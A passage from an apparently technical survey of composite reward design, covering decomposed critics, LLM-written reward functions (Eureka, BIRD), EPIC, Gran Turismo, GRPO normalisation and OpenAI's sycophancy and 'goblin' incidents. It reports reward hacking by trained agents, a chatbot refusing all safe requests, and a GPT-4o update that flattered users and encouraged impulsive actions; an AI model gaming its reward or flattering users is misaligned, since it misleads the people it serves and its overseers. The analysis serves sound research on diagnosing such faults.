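Splitting the value gives information about every component in a single run, but it isn't always faster than removing components one at a time. At the speeds measured on the walker, five ordinary SAC runs of a million steps, one with the full reward and four that each leave out one component, would take about 8 hours in total. One SAC-D run with CAGrad would take 10.7 hours. Without CAGrad it would take 2 hours, though the results on Ant show that leaving it out is risky.

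Ablation and the influence shortcut also miss different things. In the example of the bicycle with ten reward terms, ablation wrongly ruled out both the speed bonus and the progress bonus as causes, because each hid the other's effect. The influence shortcut avoids this error because it measures each component's slope separately. But it can miss a component that started a habit early in training, since that component, like a faded exploration bonus, may have no influence by the end.

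It makes sense to use the component values to choose the first ablation to run, as the team did when deciding which penalty to weaken for the walker.

Splitting the value also requires a reward that is a sum of terms, and the results are only as detailed as the split. For example, MO-Gymnasium's ready-made version of the game, *MO-Lunar-Lander*, returns four reward components, one of which combines all the shaping rewards. A designer could use it to compare shaping with fuel penalties, but not to find out whether tilt or speed was causing a problem.

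### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The influence formula needs a critic that estimates Q-values for actions, but PPO, which is widely used for robots, normally has a critic that estimates only the value of each state. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) found another way to see how components interact. They gave PPO's critic one output per component and calculated how each component alone would change the policy network. Two components conflict when the angle between their updates is more than 90 degrees. The average number of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.15 for a quadcopter to 30.71 for a humanoid robot that had to walk and handle objects.

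Their method, GCR-PPO, also acts on these conflicts by removing the part of a penalty's update that opposes a task reward, for example when the penalty is for effort. The designer has to say in advance which terms belong to the task. GCR-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard robot tasks, with an average gain of 4.6%, and tended to help more where there were more conflicts. Training took up to 54% longer.

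Splitting the critic without resolving the conflicts gave an average gain of only 2.1% on those tasks and a loss of 12% on two harder sets of tasks with extra objectives, so a designer shouldn't count on the split alone to improve performance. In another setting, however, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that separate outputs worked better than a single shared one for all three rewards used to train an image generator.

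Separate estimates can also help detect problems during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) tracks how often the components differ on whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. If these differences disappear while the total reward keeps rising, the policy has settled on a strategy that uses only one of the skills it was supposed to learn.

Other researchers have tried to see what different weights would do without retraining for each choice. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy that takes the weights of seven reward terms as an input. They changed the weights at random between training episodes, so the policy learned to handle many combinations. Training took about five days, but afterwards they could change a weight and immediately see the result.

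They used this to make a real two-legged robot perform a double pirouette. Finding suitable weights took about a day. The weights had to change during the movement, with more on speed at the start and more on smoothness at the end. Retraining for five days after each adjustment would have been impractical. But a policy trained on one fixed set of weights learned faster, so the adjustable policy may not behave exactly like one trained only on the weights a designer chooses.

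An adjustable policy may also fail to respond to its weights. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show that standard scores can miss this. For each set of weights, one common score uses the agent's best result, even if the agent produced it under different weights. They propose checking instead whether the return from each component rises as its weight rises.

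Even when a policy behaves as intended, other parts of the training system may respond as if it had failed to learn. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with adjustable weights for moving and for keeping its load in place. A common training scheme gives a robot easier terrain when it covers too little ground. But a low weight on moving is meant to make the robot more cautious, so it covers less ground even when it has learned well. The usual scheme could wrongly make the terrain easier in this case, so the team had to design one that takes the weights into account.

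## Language models that write and revise reward functions

Since 2023, several research groups have handed much of the trial and error in reward design to language models. Most of their systems repeat the same loop:

1. **Write.** A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes one or more reward functions in Python.
2. **Check.** The system tests that each function runs. Some systems also check that it ranks recorded successes above recorded failures.
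3. **Train.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each function that passes.
4. **Evaluate.** A benchmark score, a model that watches videos, or a person judges the trained agents.
5. **Revise.** The language model receives the best function with feedback on how it did, and writes new versions.

Before revising a reward function, the model has to identify what is wrong with it, much as a human designer would. It may diagnose the problem better if it is given data on how each reward component behaved during training.

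### Component feedback in Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. GPT-4 wrote 16 functions per round for five rounds, and the team ran this search five times, for a total of 400 functions per task. Each function had to return its individual components as well as their total. The system recorded every component at regular intervals during training, then sent the values and the task score to GPT-4.

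The prompt included rules for reading these numbers:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component hardly changes during training, the agent can't optimise it as written. Change its scale, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The numbers are rewards the agent has already earned, whereas component value estimates are predictions of what it will earn. Earned rewards are easy to log with any learning algorithm but easy to misread. In the pit world, the goal component stays at zero because the agent never finds the goal. A language model following the first rule might rewrite a reward that already ranks the plans correctly, and one following the second might rescale or drop the only term that describes the task. The third rule treats a large component as a sign of a problem, but a large component has no influence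 if the agent earns the same amount of it whatever it does.

An example printed in the paper shows another difficulty. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand, and one revision adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When the speed v is above 0.5, the penalty is

0.2 × e^(−5 × (v − 0.5))

The penalty is 0.2 just above the threshold but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object much faster. The penalty shown in the feedback would shrink whether the hand slowed down or sped up.

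To test whether the component feedback helped, Ma and colleagues ran Eureka again and gave GPT-4 only the task score. They scaled the results so that 0 matched training on the task measure itself and 1 matched training on a human-written reward. Without component feedback, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%, and scores fell more for robots with more joints and sensors. This was early evidence that the feedback helped, but it comes from one 2023 model. The test also measured how well the final agents performed, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 identified the right fault.

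### Automatic warnings and false alarms

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats reward writing as a debugging problem. In one task, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a MiniGrid maze. A language model wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Like the earlier bicycle agent, it learned to move in circles, and it completed the task only about 5% of the time.

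The system trains each agent for a short trial, then checks its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system reports reward hacking to the language model. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it reports that the shaping may be too weak.

To find out what helped, the team varied the feedback and ran each version about ten times. The table gives the final success rates in two mazes:

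| Feedback to the language model | Key and door | Key and corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list accounts for most of the improvement, even though it contains no information about the reward being revised. In both mazes, the further gain from specific warnings could be due to chance.

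The warnings can also be wrong. Simulated running tasks have no success signal, so the system recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of about 2,000. It reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful shaping terms.

In the corridor maze, success rose from 71% to 100% when the team switched off the reward-hacking warning. This rise could be due to chance, so it may not be further evidence of false alarms. Each figure is an average of only three runs. When the team switched off a different warning, success fell to 18%, and that fall must be due to chance because the warning could never have appeared in trials this short.

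The team also compared three language models, including the one from the earlier tests, on both mazes. This time the first attempt and the revisions used the same instructions, including the list of faults. The average effect of revising ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Thirty design choices tested in BIRD

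Published systems use different simulators, language models and amounts of training, which makes them hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods in one program. The paper compares six of them on simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the reward functions. Five trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

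The rewards varied widely in quality, even within a round. When Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, the best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. But differences between the methods were mostly small. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards in parallel, did best overall, and no other method consistently beat the rest.

The BIRD team then tested 30 design choices. They switched on each choice in Eureka, CARD and a method called RDA, wherever it applied, on nine tasks with five random seeds each. They measured the change in benchmark score relative to the normal spread of scores on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

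- judging a reward by the point in training at which the agent earned the most from it, instead of by the final agent
- giving the language model a summary of the evaluation
- scoring candidates by task success
- keeping four turns of history in the prompt.

The team tested feedback on individual components both alone and together with code that returned the components separately, and found no clear benefit either way.

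This is evidence that component feedback does not reliably improve scores across tasks and methods. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because BIRD measured how well the agents performed, not whether the language model found the fault. A model might identify the faulty term but repair it badly, or misidentify it and still improve the reward by luck. A direct test would be to plant a known fault, such as a penalty with the wrong sign, and count how often the model finds it with and without component values.

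The result also doesn't contradict Eureka's earlier test. BIRD did not vary the model that wrote the rewards, and a 2026 model may need less help than GPT-4 did in 2023. Eureka's feedback mattered most for complex robots, while BIRD's nine tasks used a robot arm and three fairly simple bodies. The published versions of Eureka and CARD already return component values, so the test of adding them may have depended mainly on RDA. Summarised feedback, which did help, can include component values.

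Some of the four successes may be luck. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, judging each by its own 95% confidence interval would still make an average of about 0.75 choices look helpful.

The team then added five simple choices to RDA, including the one about the best point in training. Two versions of the resulting method ranked first and second against the published methods. Both give the language model feedback on each subtask, which describes what the agent managed to do instead of which reward terms it earned.

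### Revised weights and the distance between rewards

Later rounds of revision brought smaller improvements. The BIRD team thinks this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusted the coefficients instead of changing the structure. Much of the automated work was therefore the same weight tuning that people do by hand.

The team also checked whether revision brought the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. They used EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. It works in three steps:

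1. Choose a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. Adjust both rewards to remove any potential-based shaping. The adjusted reward is R(s, a, s′) plus the average of γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′), where A, S and S′ are random actions and states. If R contains a shaping term γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the average contains the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two cancel.
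3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards across the sample. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0 and the same optimal policies. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

The team used EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions, to compare rewards from four methods with the benchmark's own, using 1,024 transitions from agents that were already competent. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from three methods were about 0.2 from the benchmark's and those from the fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision didn't bring them closer overall. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. On four other tasks, revision moved the rewards from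 two methods further from the benchmark's, left those from a third about as far away, and brought only CARD's closer.

A smaller distance didn't predict a better agent either. The correlation between distance and benchmark rank was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others. This can happen because very different rewards can have the same optimal policies, and because the benchmark's reward is itself a hand-designed sum that may not suit the learner best.

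EPIC can also miss differences that change the best plan. It ignores a constant added to every sampled step, so in the pit world it gives a distance of 0 between step penalties of 0.5 and 1.3. The best plan is to walk to the goal when the penalty is 0.5 and to jump into the pit when it is 1.3.

### Retuning a poor reward in Gran Turismo

If poor rewards contain the right terms with the wrong weights, retuning the weights should fix them. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in a realistic racing game. (This is not the Ma who led Eureka.) They asked for an agent that would win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship.

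GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions per round, each a weighted sum of components, and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 compared the agents using video and driving data, and one of the researchers commented on the winner. For the next round, GPT-4o received these comments and the total for each weighted component every 100 epochs of training. It could change a weight or rewrite, remove or add a component, but the prompt included advice against making many large changes at once.

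The team compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward experts had refined by hand. They set limits on how long an agent could spend touching other cars or off the course, based on the worst of five GT Sophy agents. In ten searches of four rounds each, all ten final agents stayed within the limits, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model's comments replaced the researcher's, only three of the ten stayed within the limits.

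A filter used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from the lunar-lander study to check rewards against earlier comparisons and choose five to train. The filter probably contributed little, because it took about 100 comparisons before the score was clearly better than chance at predicting which agents would win, and each round supplied ten.

To find what separated good rewards from poor ones, the team then took the reward used to train an agent that had beaten GT Sophy and adjusted the weights of the other generated rewards to match it as closely as possible on recorded races. Their average correlation with that reward rose to nearly 1, which suggests that the rewards already had similar components and differed mainly in their weights.

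Ma and colleagues tested whether better weights would produce better drivers, using two searches that had ended with poor agents. They retuned the weights of each search's final reward to match the good reward, first in correlation and then in scale, and trained new agents with three random seeds. Performance improved in one case. In the other, the agent finished in better positions but spent more time in collisions, and it didn't match the performance expected from the good reward.

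So a near-perfect correlation did not guarantee good driving, possibly because rare events can have little effect on a correlation. Suppose an agent earns a progress reward with a variance of 1 and loses 5 points for a collision, which happens independently on one step in a thousand. The collisions add only about 0.025 to the variance. A reward with no collision penalty would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the full one, even though an agent trained on it might drive much more roughly. EPIC has the same problem because it also relies on correlation.

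The experiment shows that matching the numbers on old recordings is no substitute for training a new agent and watching what it does. It used only two rewards with three seeds each, so it can't show how often retuning works.

### High scores from harmful behaviour

An automated search can also improve the score without producing the behaviour people want. BIRD includes a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. One agent earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The agent scored low on a different reward, based on human preferences, in the same simulator.

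Component feedback would reveal this only if the reward had a component for contact force. Otherwise, the language model could inspect every component and find nothing wrong.

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips on whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 humanoid agents trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team also wrote controllers by hand that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. Since these controllers had learned nothing, their high scores point to a fault in the benchmark's reward.

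The ratings are limited evidence because both raters co-wrote the paper. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. On clips that both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The simulator measured the force on the patient's arm, so that result doesn't depend on their opinions.

People are still needed when a model does the judging. When Claude Opus 5 rated completion from the clips, its ratings were furthest from the benchmark score for the highest-scoring agents, differing by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. For human raters, the gap was about 0.23 at every score level. Some of these gaps may reflect faults in the benchmark score, but the results also suggest a model judging from video may be least useful once the obvious failures are gone.

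People can help by describing faults that the score leaves out. In one Eureka experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and told GPT-4 in words what to correct. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly than the one trained on Eureka's highest-scoring reward, but its gait was steadier, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

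## Two ChatGPT faults traced to reward signals

Companies also use composite rewards to train chatbots. OpenAI has traced two faults in ChatGPT to the rewards used to train it. A 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, apparently because of a combination of changes. ChatGPT also had a habit of mentioning goblins that lasted through several models, apparently because of a single reward signal.

### How a chatbot's rewards are combined

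A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers first train it to imitate good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company tries to measure: whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

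Many of these signals come from reward models, neural networks that learn from human judgements to score new responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) combines three of them to train a chatbot. One predicts whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with "Love", one scores helpfulness based on experts' judgements, and one penalises harmful responses. The "Love" model was biased against safe behaviour. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. This works only while the safety reward has enough influence, and adding another term could reduce that influence.

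Designers can set the weights by hand or fit them to examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how a team at OpenAI did both. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it refused the request or judged the user. The estimated probability of each "yes" became a feature φ, and the total reward was

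R = reward model's score + w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + …

To fit the weights, the team generated four responses of known quality to each request. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be a polite refusal, two poor refusals and a response with forbidden content. A program then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over pairs of responses:

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

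The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If they score 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the team could check the rankings on new examples before training a chatbot.

For comparison, they also set weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplied them all by ten. The results for a medium-sized model were:

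| Weights | Avoids forbidden content | Answers safe requests | Refuses in the right style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

(The headings for the first two measures appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix, so this table follows its text.)

The fitted weights led to fewer needless refusals but slightly more forbidden content. The two hand-set versions of the weights have the same proportions and differ only in their size relative to the reward model's score. That difference alone raised the share of refusals in the right style from 3% to 68%.

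### The update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

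This could happen without anyone changing an existing reward term. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give either a candid response or a flattering one. The numbers below are made up and already include the weights.

| Reward | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Style | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **Old total** | **1.40** | **1.20** |
| Old total + user ratings (0.60 and 0.75) | 2.00 | 1.95 |
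| Old total + another new term (0.40 and 0.50) | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| **Old total + both new terms** | **2.40** | **2.45** |

The candid response still scores higher when the designer adds either new term alone, so testing each term separately would not reveal a reversal. When the designer adds both, the flattering response scores higher because its 0.35 advantage on the other terms outweighs the candid response's unchanged 0.30 advantage on the primary signal.

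This fault needs both new terms, unlike the bicycle's circling, which either of two bonuses was enough to sustain. Removing either term would therefore restore the old ranking, and an ablation would make each look like the cause. Raising the weight of the primary signal by a quarter would also put the candid response ahead, so you couldn't conclude from a successful repair that a single term was at fault.

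The example simplifies the real update, in which the changes to memory and data may not have been reward terms at all.

### Tests that missed the flattery

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

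OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The ratings had also become part of the reward, so a model that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up could do well in the test for the same reason it had scored well in training. A measure outside the reward would have been a better check.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company was changing how it collected and used feedback to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the fuller account a few days later, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and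 to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking them.

The rollback removed every change at once, so OpenAI couldn't tell from it which ones mattered. Retraining without the user-rating signal would have been more informative, and the same kind of ablation could have confirmed the diagnosis for the walking robot. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model this way, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

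### The goblins

The other fault, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", was easier to recognise. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

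Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy setting's system prompt could explain some of the goblin mentions, since it told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The concentration of mentions in that setting therefore didn't prove that a reward was responsible. But mentions had been rising from model to model, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

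OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to give higher scores to the responses with the creature words.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not the share of responses that mentioned goblins or the amount by which the words raised a response's score. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in scores was or how many datasets it checked.

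Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that tasks about fantasy creatures happen to earn high scores. But responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. A stricter test, which OpenAI's account doesn't include, would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the response unchanged and score it again. Even if the word itself made no difference to the score, training could still have encouraged goblins by rewarding the responses that contained them.

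### How the habit outlasted its reward

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model received the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion, though they started much lower without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

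This can happen because the same neural network writes all the responses, so rewarding mentions of goblins after one prompt can make them more likely after others too.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's responses, and developers reused some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whatever its examples contain, the model then learned to mention goblins even without a reward for them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

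OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of "goblin" in one version of GPT-5.4 fell. The drop is weak evidence about whether the model had changed, because mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about two-thirds if Nerdy users had switched to the ordinary style and the model had stayed the same.

OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a reward stops it from encouraging a habit, but doesn't undo what the model has already learned or clean the examples it has already produced. The same problem affected the agent that kept going down a corridor after its exploration bonus had faded.

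OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users had spotted this instruction before OpenAI explained it. The instruction suppressed the mentions without retraining the model, and OpenAI published a command to remove it for users who wanted the goblins back.

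### Why one diagnosis is stronger

The goblins were easier to trace than the flattery, partly because a computer can count the word "goblin". No single word identifies flattery, and a warm response may be appropriate in one conversation and harmful in another.

Diagnosing the two faults also requires different comparisons. To find a signal that favours goblins, OpenAI could score responses with and without the word under each signal. The same method might show that user ratings favour flattery, but not whether they cause the model to flatter. In the invented example, user ratings favour the flattering response by the same amount whether the model ends up candid or not. To find the cause, a designer would need to compare the totals with and without each change, including combinations of changes.

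A team can confirm this kind of diagnosis by correcting the data and retraining, as Mu and colleagues did with an earlier fault. When they first trained a chatbot with a reward model that had learned from human safety ratings, the chatbot refused every safe request in their test. The reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful responses, and only a third of its examples of safe requests included a refusal that people had marked as bad. The team added more bad refusals, retrained the reward model, and got a chatbot that no longer refused everything. The goblin account describes a similar comparison of scores and a similar repair to the data, but gives no results from a model trained entirely after the repair.

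The explanations for the flattery and the goblins both come from OpenAI. Users saw the symptoms, but OpenAI hasn't published the weights, scores or training data that outsiders would need to check the causes.

### Normalising rewards together or separately

Published research offers a closer look at what can go wrong when several rewards train one language model. Much of it uses GRPO, which converts each response's total reward into an advantage over its group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward that varies most tends to dominate this calculation. If the rewards are independent, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

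reward's standard deviation / total's standard deviation

If the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. Their correlations with the total are therefore 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has very little influence even though both have a weight of 1. Normalising the rewards before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

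The team tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, so it dominated training under ordinary GRPO. A version of Llama, Meta's language model, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its "translations" was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated this model's output above the untrained model's only 36% of the time. With separate normalisation, the figure was 69%. Two other language models improved under ordinary GRPO, but improved more with separate normalisation.

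*GDPO* also normalises rewards separately, and it modestly improved results on tool use. The smaller of two models had to choose the right software tool and write its request in the right format. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of its responses in the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler fix, which kept GRPO but stopped dividing by the spread of each group's rewards, produced no correctly formatted responses.

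Separate normalisation can still lose information. Suppose two responses are correct but badly formatted, and a third is well formatted but wrong. Each meets one of the two criteria and has a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, the separately normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for correctness and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for format, which also add up to zero for each response, although *GDPO* presents this case as one where its method would keep the difference. The designer has to give one criterion more weight before the model can learn to prefer either kind of response.

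The effect of a fixed weight can also change during training. *SAW* (2026) trained a model to use tools and found that its correctness reward levelled off quickly while its format reward kept changing. Once all the responses in a group earn the same amount from one reward, that reward no longer affects how they compare, whatever its weight. *SAW* therefore adjusts the weights as training progresses. This may help the model learn, but it gives a designer something else to check.

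### When one reward is easier to earn

Giving two rewards equal influence can be a problem if one is much easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the results for a model with four billion parameters. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was right.

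| Reward | Solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness + brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With nine tokens, the model could do little more than guess, but guessing can earn the highest summed reward. Suppose a guess is never right but always earns 1 for brevity, while a long solution earns nothing for brevity and earns 1 for correctness 90% of the time. Guessing then earns 1 and solving earns 0.9 on average, so more training would only make the model guess more consistently.

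GRPO can cancel the effect of reducing the weight on brevity, which would otherwise fix the problem in that example. On a hard problem, two responses may both be wrong, one brief and one long. With a brevity weight of 0.1, they get rewards of 0.1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, which gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, the same as with a weight of 1. So on problems the model can't yet solve, a small brevity weight pushes it towards short responses as strongly as a large one.

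The researchers also tried a deliberately faulty reward for giving negative answers. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the four-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of the problems, but a smaller model trained with the same weights solved only 4%. As in Hungry-Thirsty, whether the reward worked depended on the learner.

*GDPO* found a milder version of the problem with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a model exceeded the limit on AIME, a difficult maths competition. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Models probably did better here than in Li and colleagues' experiment because they had enough tokens to solve a problem, which the 200-token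 limit in that experiment often prevented.

Making one reward depend on another in this way is called gating. Li and colleagues use the formula

R = correct × (1 + λ × brief) / (1 + λ)

where "correct" and "brief" are each 0 or 1. With λ set to 1, a wrong response earns 0, a long correct one earns 0.5 and a brief correct one earns 1. The model can no longer gain by giving up correctness for brevity. The price was a small loss of accuracy compared with training on correctness alone.

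*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training runs, also supports gating. Four variants of separate normalisation failed to beat a single gated reward, and the account attributes most of the failures to a diluted correctness signal or conflicts between rewards. This evidence is weak because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory.

Gating depends on a main reward that the designer can trust. Maths problems have answer keys, but there is no equivalent for checking whether advice about a business plan is candid. Li and colleagues choose the main reward by briefly training a separate copy of the model on each signal and selecting the signal that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried, but all the rival rewards were artificial, made for the experiment. The researchers also warn that a small change doesn't guarantee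 a trustworthy signal. If a model already flattered its users, for example, a reward for flattery might change it very little and be chosen as the main reward.
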